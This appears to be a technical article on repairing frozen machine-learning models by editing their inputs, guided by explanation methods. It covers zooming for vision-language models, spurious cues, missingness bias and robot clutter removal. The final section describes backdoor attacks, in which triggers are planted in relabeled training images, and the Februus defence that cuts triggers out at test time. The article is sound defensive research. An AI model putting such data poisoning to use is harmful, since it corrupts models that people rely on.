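# Using model explanations to design test-time input changes that repair behavior without retraining

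## Repairing behavior by changing the input

A trained machine-learning model can fail on an input and succeed on a slightly altered version of it. An engineer who finds out what in the input caused the failure can alter that part before the model receives it, without changing the model. The alteration might be a tighter crop of a photograph, a deleted sentence or an extra line of instructions. The model remains as faulty as before, but these repairs usually cost far less than retraining, and some work on commercial models whose makers keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) private.

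In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) asked BLIP-2, a 2023 vision-language model (a model that takes an image and a question and answers in words), to read some small lettering in a photograph. It answered "ama" instead of "moma", but answered correctly when given the same question with an enlarged view of the same spot. In another photograph, BLIP-2 at first missed a small street sign altogether, and the probability it assigned to the correct answer rose as the crop tightened around the sign.

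Vision-language models newer than BLIP-2 still miss objects that occupy too little of the image they receive. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, found this by sending about 187,000 requests to 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked current commercial models 601 questions about small details in large photographs. Cutting each photograph into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of two Claude and two Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points.

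### The model and the system around it

A frozen model f is a trained model whose weights and internal computation stay fixed. Given an input x, it returns the answer f(x). If a function g changes the input first, the user gets f(g(x)) instead. The change g is an input-side repair if its purpose is to correct the behavior of f.

The same f appears in both expressions, so the repair changes the combined system of f and g but not the model itself. The old failure returns if someone sends x to the model directly or copies the weights into another product without g. A masked flaw is a fault that an input change hides on some inputs but that still controls the model's behavior on others.

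In an experiment in *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses, then trained an image classifier for one pass through the data. Accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%. The circle is a false cue (also called a shortcut or spurious feature), meaning an input feature that predicted the answer in training but does not bear on the task. An engineer could paint over white circles in all incoming pictures, which would stop the errors they cause. But the weights would still tie circles to sunglasses, so a white plate that wasn't painted over might still cause the error.

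An input change can only draw on abilities that f already has, and whether it works also depends on the data. A frozen model has latent competence if it can do the task once the input is in a suitable form. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) found a good deal of latent competence in three open vision-language models. They showed the models images with about 17 times fewer pixels than the originals and collected the wrong answers that a sharp close-up of the right region corrected. They then replaced the close-up with an enlargement of the blurry pixels the models had already received. This added no new information about the scene but still fixed 47% to 73% of these failures.

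Some errors that seem to come from the model arise before the image reaches it. Commercial services resize images, so the customer is already using f(r(x)), where r is the vendor's resizing. Vohra and Xu calculate that a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000 by 6000 drone photograph reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide. Tiling avoids that loss, but this cannot fully explain its benefit, because tiles still added 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 304 questions whose photographs Claude received at full size.

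### Explanations and the access they need

An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output, such as a heat map over pixels or an analysis of internal components. An attribution is an explanation that scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Attribution methods differ in the access they need to the model. Some need only its outputs. Others need gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input value changes. Software computes these by working backward through the model. Still other methods need to read the model's internal values.

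Perturbation tests need only the model's outputs. The tester alters one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2013 by sliding a grey square across images, as *Convolutional Neural Network Models and Interpretability for the Anisotropic Reynolds Stress Tensor* (2021) recounts. That paper applies the idea to a model of turbulent flow by setting velocity gradients to zero in a sliding window. For microscope images of tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that large masks remove several features at once, small masks give unstable scores, and blank patches create textures that no tissue has. An image with such a patch is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model trained on, so the output may change because of the patch itself rather than because of what it covers. Repairs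 that mask part of an image carry the same risk.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a single prediction among the input features using the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets to evaluate, so exact values are impractical to compute for an image or a long prompt. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes two ways to avoid this problem. Kernel SHAP estimates the values for any model from its outputs, assuming that the features are independent and the model is roughly linear. Other versions use the structure of one kind of model, such as decision trees.

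Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), needs gradients. It starts from a neutral baseline x′, for images often a black picture, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the score of one answer, and the values IGᵢ over the whole input add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a sum approximates the integral. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5%, and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

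*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser heat map for convolutional networks, an older family of image models. It requires gradients and the values in the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to some visual pattern and preserves its rough location in the image. The method weights each channel by the gradient of the chosen answer, then sums the weighted channels to produce the map.

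Layer-wise relevance propagation needs access to the model's internals throughout. It starts from the output score and redistributes it backward layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the neurons' contributions in every layer as adding up to the prediction. The method can still require little computation, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as a single backward pass with modified gradient rules.

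Attention maps take almost no extra work to obtain for anyone with access to the internals of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language and vision-language models. A transformer computes weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input, and an attention map displays those weights over the input. Researchers have long disputed whether these maps explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that the alternative weights performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test. The experiments in both papers mostly used older recurrent networks. The standard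 for repair is lower in one way, since a map can be wrong about why the model gave its answer and still mark an image region worth enlarging.

Methods in the last family analyze a model's internal components. A researcher might copy internal values from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes (activation patching), or look for directions in those values that correspond to a concept. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains language models to predict in words how an output would change under such internal experiments, and also when parts of the input are deleted.

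In practice, access to the model limits the choice of explanation method. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods require weights and activations (the values a model computes internally as it runs), while many of the strongest models are proprietary. A customer of such a model can only use perturbation tests and Kernel SHAP, or diagnose an open model and hope the diagnosis carries over.

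### What counts as an input change

For images, g can crop, resample (render all or part of the image at another size), mask a region with a flat color, or inpaint it (fill it with plausible background). For text, g can remove, reorder or reword passages, or add instructions.

The explanation may draw on anything inside f, but the repair may change only x. This rules out attention steering, which adjusts attention weights during a run so that the model draws more on a chosen part of the input. It also rules out activation edits, such as the steering in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which changes the model's internal representation of a concept during a run. Weight edits are excluded even when attribution guides them, as in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), which uses attribution to pick the layer to edit. Retraining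 is excluded because it changes f. For example, *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) trains models to pick up fine detail without any zoom and reports average gains of about five points across 25 benchmarks.

Models that crop images for themselves are a borderline case of repair by input change. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini, since retired from ChatGPT, which could crop, zoom and rotate a user's image while reasoning about it. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a Google model that does the same by writing Python code. The weights stay fixed during use and the crop arrives as new input, so f(g(x)) still applies, but the model has learned in training to carry out g itself. An outside repair has to improve on what such a model already does unprompted.

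### A fresh explanation for every input, or one fixed rule

A repair can use a new explanation computed for each input at run time. Attention sorting is an example from text. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) addresses language models that neglect relevant documents early in a long prompt. The procedure generates one token (a word or piece of a word), measures how much attention each document received, and moves the most attended documents to the end. It repeats these steps before generating the answer. It reads the model's internals but changes only the order of the text. The repetition delays the answer. As *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) points out, five rounds mean five cycles of sorting and generating. Attention-guided cropping is the counterpart for images. A drawback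 of all such methods is that they rely on the model's internals for exactly the inputs where the model may be going wrong.

Alternatively, an engineer studies explanations for a sample of failures, decides what went wrong, and writes one rule for every later input. The rule is easy to apply and, once written, needs no access to the model's internals. But it also changes inputs that don't have the problem it was written to fix. Shi and colleagues measured this effect with a fixed recipe for technical drawings, which rescales each drawing so that its symbols are 44 pixels wide and then cuts it into tiles. They measured symbol size in image tokens (the small patches into which a model divides a picture) per side. On a very large sheet, the recipe increased symbol size from 0.40 tokens to about 1.4, as intended. On a small sheet, it shrank symbols from 2.86 tokens to 1.40, and GPT-5.4 found only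 three quarters of them, whereas it had found them all before.

### Four quantities for judging a repair

A repair may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the explanation used to design it. Four quantities, all computed on the same test cases, show whether the explanation contributed to the gain.

- Gain over no change: correct answers from f(g(x)) minus correct answers from f(x).
- Gain over a sham edit: the same subtraction, with a control in place of f(x). A sham edit is the same input change applied to a random or irrelevant part.
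- Gain over an edit chosen without the explanation: the comparison is now with a sensible alternative, such as a crop from an off-the-shelf text detector.
- Collateral harm: the cases that the model handled properly before the input change and handles wrongly after it.

Suppose a frozen model correctly reads 60 of 100 photographs of signs (the numbers are invented), and an engineer tries three ways of adding an enlarged crop.

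| Input to the frozen model | Correct of 100 | Fixed, of the 40 failures | Spoiled, of the 60 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph unchanged | 60 | – | – |
| Crop chosen by the explanation | 78 | 22 | 4 |
| Sham: random crop of equal size | 63 | 6 | 3 |
| Crop chosen by a text detector | 74 | 19 | 5 |

The net gain over no change is 18, after subtracting collateral harm of 4. The gain over the sham is 15, so most of the improvement depends on enlarging the right place. The gain over the text detector is only 4, which may be due to chance. If the two crops led to different outcomes on ten photographs, with seven favoring the explanation and three favoring the text detector, ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven about a third of the time. These results support using the crop, but they are weak evidence that the heat map chooses where to crop better than the text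 detector does.

Sham edits are useful controls because irrelevant changes can also fix answers. Ge and colleagues took failures on two benchmarks and blanked out everything except one region. Keeping the correct region fixed 23% to 38% of the failures, while keeping a random region, placed clear of the target where possible, fixed 9% to 15%. *When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two comparisons to single zooms by models that choose their own crops, but measures the probability of the right answer instead of counting fixed answers. Decision value is the gain over answering immediately, and evidence value is the gain over random patches of the same size. The paper credits each zoom with only the smaller of the two. By that standard, 47% to 84% of the zooms and other image calls by existing agents, averaged over three benchmarks, were spurious.

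Comparisons with an edit chosen without the explanation are rarer, and their results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used the attention of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, to choose crops, which raised its accuracy on questions about text in images from 47.8% to 55.2%. Crops chosen by three outside vision tools reached 49.4% at best. On current services, plain tiling is a much stronger alternative. Vohra and Xu compared it with a two-step zoom, in which the model first names the region it needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the zoom scored 83.0% and tiling 80.5%, a difference within the margin of error. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, tiling scored higher, at 83.5% to 81.0%. The zoom's clearer advantage was that it used only about 40% as many image tokens as tiling.

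Collateral harm matters most when there is little left to repair. In tests by Ge and colleagues, zooming in on heavily shrunken photographs rescued 75 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on one benchmark and spoiled 6. The same kind of zoom rescued 19 of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and spoiled 39 on 1,000 questions about text in images that were at full resolution from the start. Overall accuracy in this second test still stayed at 75%, because the rescue count leaves out some corrected answers, such as those that a random crop also fixed.

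Some of the spoiled answers are noise. Vohra and Xu found 8 to 37 questions per model that the model answered correctly with the whole photograph but incorrectly with tiles. In a separate test with printed codes, they sent a tenth of the images a second time unchanged, and 84% to 100% of the repeated readings matched. Collateral harm is hard to interpret without a second run on the unchanged inputs to show how many answers flip by chance.

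## What theory says an input change can and cannot fix

Suppose an explanation has pointed to the cause of a failure, and an engineer has written an edit g to remove it. Whether the frozen model then answers correctly depends on four conditions:

- The model has latent competence, so it can do the task once the obstacle is gone.
- The edit reaches the real cause of the failure, and all of it.
- The edited input stays close to the training distribution, the range of inputs the model learned from.
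- The edit keeps the information that the task needs.

### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

For example, a classifier might receive two features, c and s, each +1 or −1, and output the sign of c + 2s. The label is +1 or −1 equally often. The true cue c matches the label 90% of the time. The false cue s usually matched the label in training but is random in deployment. Since 2s always outweighs c, the output is the sign of s, and accuracy in deployment is 50%. Setting s to 0 makes the output the sign of c, which raises accuracy to 90%.

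A second classifier puts no weight on c and outputs the sign of 2s. It gives the same answers as the first on unedited inputs, but after the edit its score is always 0, so it can only guess. Answers to unedited inputs can't distinguish the two classifiers, so latent competence needs a separate test.

Removing s can lower accuracy if the classifier also relies on a second random false cue, t. Suppose the classifier outputs the sign of c + 2s + 1.5t. On half the inputs, s and t agree and together contribute 3.5, which c cannot overturn, so accuracy is 50%. On the other half, they nearly cancel, leaving 0.5, so c decides the answer and accuracy is 90%. Overall accuracy is therefore 70%. Removing s leaves nothing to offset t, which always outweighs c, so accuracy falls to 50%.

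| Classifier (sign of) | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c + 2s | none | 50% |
| c + 2s | s set to 0 | 90% |
| 2s | s set to 0 | 50% |
| c + 2s + 1.5t | none | 70% |
| c + 2s + 1.5t | s set to 0 | 50% |
| c + 2s + 1.5t | s and t set to 0 | 90% |

A correct attribution would not have prevented the harm. Computed against a reference value of 0, the Shapley values here are exactly c, 2s and 1.5t. They correctly rank s as the strongest influence, but an engineer who acts on that ranking loses 20 points. Trained image classifiers show a similar pattern, which researchers call the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, where suppressing one shortcut strengthens another.

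### How much an edit can add

A fixed transform creates no information about the label. Write y for the label and z = g(x) for the edited input. Because g works from x alone, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy in two-class problems, that the best possible classifier on z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier on x. In the toy example, the best possible classifier returns c and is 90% accurate. Removing s raised the frozen classifier to that accuracy, and no other edit of c and s could have raised it further.

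Most trained models, even good ones, fall short of the best achievable accuracy. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that separates two clouds of points in many dimensions by assigning each new point to the nearer class average, estimated from training data. With ten training examples per class, 1,000 dimensions and cloud centers four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Projecting the data onto 100 dimensions that preserve the distance between the centers reduces the error to about 10%, while the lowest possible error is 2.3%. Their classifier isn't frozen, though, because it recomputes its averages after the projection. For a pretrained classifier whose inputs have drifted from its training data, they consider it obvious that processing the inputs to reduce that drift should help.

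Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that captures what such processing achieves. Let V be the set of models a predictor may use. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer) that any model in V achieves with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the ciphertext is as informative as the plain text, but a language model can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

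Xu and colleagues describe this as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says the same effect does not violate it, because the transform only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about terminology, since the inequality applies to Shannon information and does not limit usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops another measure of information for observers with limited computing power, and computation can create information under that measure too.

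These theories don't carry over directly to frozen models. Usable information assumes that someone picks the best model in V after the transform, whereas a frozen model is a single function picked beforehand. For example, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order doesn't hurt a family of linear classifiers, because retraining can shuffle the weights to match, but it would ruin a frozen image model. Repair therefore depends on how the errors of this particular f change between x and g(x). Ge and colleagues made this kind of edit when they enlarged pixels the model had already received.

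An outside tool can add knowledge about how to read x or new evidence about the case. A text detector adds knowledge learned from other data. It can point f to the right place, but the combined system still works from x alone and stays under the ceiling. A web search or a second photograph adds new evidence, so z no longer depends on x alone and the ceiling can rise. A crop from the original file does the same for a model that would otherwise receive only a shrunken copy. At the extreme, the tool solves the task and writes the answer into the prompt for f to copy. The system is then correct, but its success is evidence of the tool's competence and provides little evidence of f's latent competence.

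### Do models that rely on false cues still learn the true ones?

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of images. They took a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on several versions of the dataset. They tested each model on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

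| Training images | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the model trained without counterexamples could classify birds well once the background was removed. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the worst group is chosen from only two groups for grey pictures instead of four. The last row shows that a background can also do harm without being a false cue. A model trained on plain grey lost 20 points when scenery was added, although it had never learned to associate scenery with birds. But familiar scenery that didn't predict the bird caused a loss of only about three points, so most of the 20-point gain in the second row probably comes from removing the false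 cue.

The same paper supports the additive form of the toy classifier. On Waterbirds, the model's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Kirichenko and colleagues did not use model explanations to make these edits. They had assembled the pictures and knew which pixels belonged to the bird, so an edit guided by a heat map would probably do worse.

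Their better-known result comes from changing weights rather than inputs, but it tests whether the network's internal features include the true cue. They retrained only the last layer, using a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Much of this accuracy came from pretraining on ImageNet. Without it, the same procedure reached only 53.9%, which they attribute to the small size of Waterbirds, about 4,800 training images. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the procedure still reached 85.0% without ImageNet.

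Last-layer retraining can overstate the latent competence that an input change could bring out. If the last layer gives the true cue no weight, retraining can add some, but removing the false cue from the input cannot. The retrained layer may also draw on features that the network learned for something else. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with two-part images, in which an easy digit on top was the false cue and a harder picture below was the true one. A network trained only on the top digits reached about 92% accuracy on lower halves showing clothing once its last layer was retrained. A network trained on both halves, with a digit that always matched the label, did about equally well, so success after retraining did not show that a network had learned the true cue.

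Later work has narrowed the claim. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyze a two-layer linear network and show that the outcome depends on noise, meaning how loosely each cue is tied to the label. The best fit to the training data gives the true cue this share of the weight:

α = η²_false / (η²_true + η²_false)

where η is the standard deviation of each cue's noise. If the true cue is twice as noisy as the false one, its share is one fifth. When the true cue is the less noisy of the two, last-layer retraining comes close to the best possible error, and when it is the noisier one, training can leave features worse than those the network started with. Waterbirds is a favorable case by their account, with noise of 0% for the bird and 5% for the background.

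A feature's size, as well as its noise, affects how much a classifier relies on it. A classifier trained with a penalty on squared weights relies more on features with large values, because they need only small weights. A feature five times larger has the same effect on the score for one twenty-fifth of the penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this favors false cues that vary strongly across the data. In the paper's simulation, the classifier used the enlarged false cue for most examples and fitted the exceptions with random noise. Rescaling the features to equal variance before fitting made it rely much more on the true cue.

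*Complexity Matters* (2024) followed networks during training and found that stronger or simpler false cues slow the learning of true ones. The networks formed a separate subnetwork for each, and kept the false cue even after they had fully learned the true one. This is encouraging for input-side repair, because the network can still use the true cue when an input change removes the false one. However, the flaw remains in the network, masked by the input change. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, add that last-layer retraining succeeds mainly because the new data has a better balance of groups, and only if the original training produced both kinds of feature.

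Where the correction happens also matters. Many image networks average their features over the whole picture before the last layer, which blends bird and background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reweights the features before that averaging, when bird and background are easier to separate by location, and beats last-layer retraining on every dataset tested. An input edit acts even earlier, before the network has mixed anything, but it requires finding the right pixels without the help of learned features.

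### When an attribution credits a cue the model never uses

An attribution can mislead an engineer about the cause even if the software computes it perfectly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such score depends on how we define a feature's absence. One version of SHAP replaces absent features with reference values, while another averages over their likely values given the features that are present. The two versions agree only when the features are independent.

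The toy classifier that outputs the sign of 2s never uses c, but the averaging version can still give c credit. Suppose that in training c matched the label 90% of the time and s matched it 95% of the time, with independent errors, so that c predicts s fairly well. For an input with both features at +1, the reference-value version credits s with the full score of 2 and c with nothing, while the averaging version credits s with 1.28 and c with 0.72. An engineer reading the second set of scores might conclude that the classifier has learned the true cue and that removing s will repair it, but removing s will leave the classifier guessing. As Sarpong and Commey note, attributions describe causes only under assumptions that papers rarely state.

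### Blank regions that push the answer

Setting s to 0 was harmless in the toy example because 0 contributes nothing to a sum, but a blacked-out region in a photograph may still affect the classifier's output. Suppose the region contributes an amount b, and the true cue c has weight w. After the edit, the classifier outputs the sign of wc + b. Accuracy is 90% as long as b is smaller in magnitude than w. Once b is larger, the classifier gives every input the same answer, and accuracy falls to 50%. A model that gives the true cue more weight can therefore tolerate an edit with a larger b.

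Kirichenko and colleagues point to a possible example in their two-part images. They removed the false cue by blacking out the top half, which had shown a 0 or a 1. But a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat a black half as evidence for a 1.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they call missingness bias. They blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's answers. When half of each image was black, the answers shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network often changed its answer even when they blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed answers had little to do with the picture.

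The same bias damages the explanations that guide repairs. LIME, a perturbation method, masks many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight mask colors, and the regions it ranked highest agreed across colors barely more than random rankings would. A perturbation test can therefore rate a region as important because of the mask's color. An engineer who then masks that region will see the answer change and take this as confirmation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) discusses the same risk for any test that judges explanations by editing a frozen model's inputs. Retraining on edited inputs reduces the risk, but the result then describes a different model.

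Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them missing. Jain and colleagues found that dropping patches altogether removed most of the missingness bias. This changes the model's internal computation, so it is not an input-side repair. Transformers that receive blacked-out pixels can still show the bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumor visible.

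Sridhar and colleagues leave the model frozen and correct its output. They multiply its class scores by a small matrix and add an offset, both fitted on pairs of intact and masked inputs. In the toy example, this amounts to estimating b and subtracting it. Across medical images, text and tables, the correction often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. It needs the model's numerical scores, which many commercial services don't provide. They also fit it so that the answer on a masked input matches the answer on the intact one, so if the model gets the intact input wrong, the correction is fitted to restore the error. To use the method for repair, an engineer would have to fit it on known labels, or on inputs that the model already handled properly.

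An engineer could use a more realistic fill than black, but Sridhar and colleagues found that replacement values such as the average pixel color worked inconsistently. The toy classifier suggests a deeper problem. Its training inputs always had s at +1 or −1, usually matching the label, so an engineer would need to know the label already to make a deployment input look like training data. Choosing +1 or −1 at random looks natural but leaves accuracy at 50%. Running the classifier once with each value and adding the scores gives (c + 2) + (c − 2) = 2c, which restores 90% accuracy with no unfamiliar input. Adding the final answers instead would not work, because they always cancel.

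### What an edit throws away

The data-processing inequality also implies that f cannot recover information that g deletes. Suppose the edit that removes s and t from the three-feature classifier also removes c on a fraction q of inputs, so the classifier has to guess on those inputs with 50% accuracy. Overall accuracy is then (90 − 40q)%, and the edit beats the unedited 70% only if it preserves c on more than half of the inputs.

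A cue that an engineer calls false may still help predict the label. If s matches the label with probability p in deployment, the classifier c + 2s is right with probability p before the edit and 90% of the time after it, so the edit lowers accuracy when p is above 0.9. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds involved the same tradeoff. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. That average weights the groups as in the training data, where the background usually predicts the correct label. An explanation can show that the model relies on the background, but whether that is a fault depends on the images the model receives in deployment. An engineer therefore needs labeled examples from deployment before deciding to remove the reliance.

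## Experiments in which the false cue is known

The toy classifiers in the previous section had labeled cues, so the false one was known. When a real model fails, an explanation may point to a feature, but there is usually no independent record of what misled the model. Researchers can create that record by planting a false cue or by labeling one already in the data. They can then check separately whether the explanation found the cue and whether removing it restored the behavior. If the repair fails, they can also tell whether the explanation missed the cue or the edit itself caused damage.

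Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to confirm a false cue in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and heat maps for a ResNet-50 highlighted it. To test whether the network relied on the watermark, they laid a similar one over every picture in ImageNet's validation set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. The new watermark used different words from the old ones, so the presence of a watermark affected the network more than its wording did. An input-side repair has to remove the cue while leaving the rest of the input usable.

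### Clearing a robot's view

Vision-language-action models take a camera picture and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) found that a few irrelevant objects on a kitchen counter could make two such models fail much more often. The researchers put the objects there, so they knew that the task didn't depend on them. The objects aren't false cues in the strict sense, though, because they may not have predicted any movement in training.

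Their repair, BYOVLA (Bring Your Own Vision-Language-Action model), needs only the robot model's outputs. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, receives the first camera picture, the instruction and five worked examples. It lists the objects that are irrelevant to the task.
2. A segmentation model, which outlines objects in pictures, finds the pixels that belong to each listed object.
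3. A perturbation test blurs one listed object at a time and measures how far the robot's planned movement changes.
4. If the change reaches a threshold, an inpainting program removes that object from the picture. The other objects stay.
5. The robot model receives the edited picture and acts on it.

The measurement in the third step is

Δ(o, r) = (1 / KT) · Σₖ Σₜ √⟨w Δaₖₜ, Δaₖₜ⟩

Here o is the camera picture, r is the blurred region, K is the number of movement plans sampled from each version of the picture, and T is the planning horizon. Δaₖₜ is the difference between the actions planned at step t with and without the blur. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the state of the gripper. Hancock and colleagues set the weights w to 1 for position and 0 for everything else. The square root is then the distance between two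 planned displacements, and Δ is roughly the average of those distances.

They set the threshold for objects at 2 millimeters. They started from 5 millimeters, a value taken from 60 scenes in a public robot dataset, and lowered it after a few trials in their own toy kitchen. The threshold is therefore partly fitted to the place where they tested it. It also has to exceed the variation caused by the model's own randomness. Octo, one of the two robot models, samples its plans, so two plans made from the same unblurred picture would differ a little.

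Octo's task was to put a carrot on a yellow plate. Its success rate was 67% on a clear counter and about 40 percentage points lower with an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut nearby. BYOVLA restored the original success rate. Hancock and colleagues also tried replacing the blur test with Grad-CAM or removing every object that GPT-4o had listed, but neither alternative fully restored it.

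In one trial, the robot placed the carrot on the plate after BYOVLA erased the towel, the orange and the donut, but failed when the researchers also erased the knife and the cup. They suggest that Octo's training data included many cluttered scenes, so a counter emptied by inpainting was further out of distribution than one with a few objects left. They didn't test this explanation separately. Grad-CAM, by contrast, missed most of the objects that affected Octo. The researchers applied it to one middle layer of the transformer and kept the top quarter of the scores, and other choices might have produced a better map.

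Each result for Octo with cluttered objects comes from 30 trials. At a success rate of 67%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 30) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 points either way. The harm from the clutter is clear despite this, since the margin on a 40-point difference between two such rates is about 23 points. Comparisons between repairs are less certain. With 30 trials each, two methods would need success rates about 24 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. The researchers also kept the camera angle and the arrangement of the clutter fixed, and moved only the carrot, by 1 to 3 centimeters. These margins therefore describe one scene and can't show how well the repair would work in another kitchen.

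OpenVLA, a much larger robot model, gave a different result. It always succeeded at putting an eggplant in a pot on a clear stove, and clutter lowered its success rate by 40 points. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points, but so did removing everything on GPT-4o's list, so the perturbation test added little. With 15 trials per method, a gain of this size is three or four extra successes. The margin of error on a rise from 60% to 80% is about 32 points, so even the benefit of the repair is uncertain. GPT-4o also often overlooked some pan lids on the stove, and the perturbation test only checks objects on GPT-4o's list.

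Hancock and colleagues' method produced similar gains of about 25 points when they changed the kitchen tiles behind Octo's task to yellow. For backgrounds, the method adds random noise instead of blur, then recolors the region until the planned movement is no longer sensitive to it. The object version takes about two seconds, plus up to three for GPT-4o, while Octo normally chooses 13 actions a second. The delay was acceptable because nothing in the scenes moved, so one edit plan made at the start was enough. Repeating the test throughout the task brought no further benefit. A robot working around people would probably need to repeat the test and wait each time for the result.

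### Cutting out planted triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small object, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model behaves normally unless a picture contains the trigger. The trigger is in effect a planted false cue, much stronger than a donut beside a carrot. In a typical example, a model classifies a stop sign correctly but classifies the same sign with a flower sticker as a speed limit sign.

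*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) repairs the picture before such a model receives it. It runs Grad-CAM for the predicted class, scales the heat map from 0 to 1, cuts out the region above a threshold and covers it with a neutral color. A separate network, trained on unlabeled clean pictures, then fills the hole with plausible content, and the backdoored model classifies the result. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, but the researchers know, so they can measure how often the attack still works.

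| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on repaired pictures that had a trigger | Accuracy on clean pictures, before | Accuracy on clean pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 0.25% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
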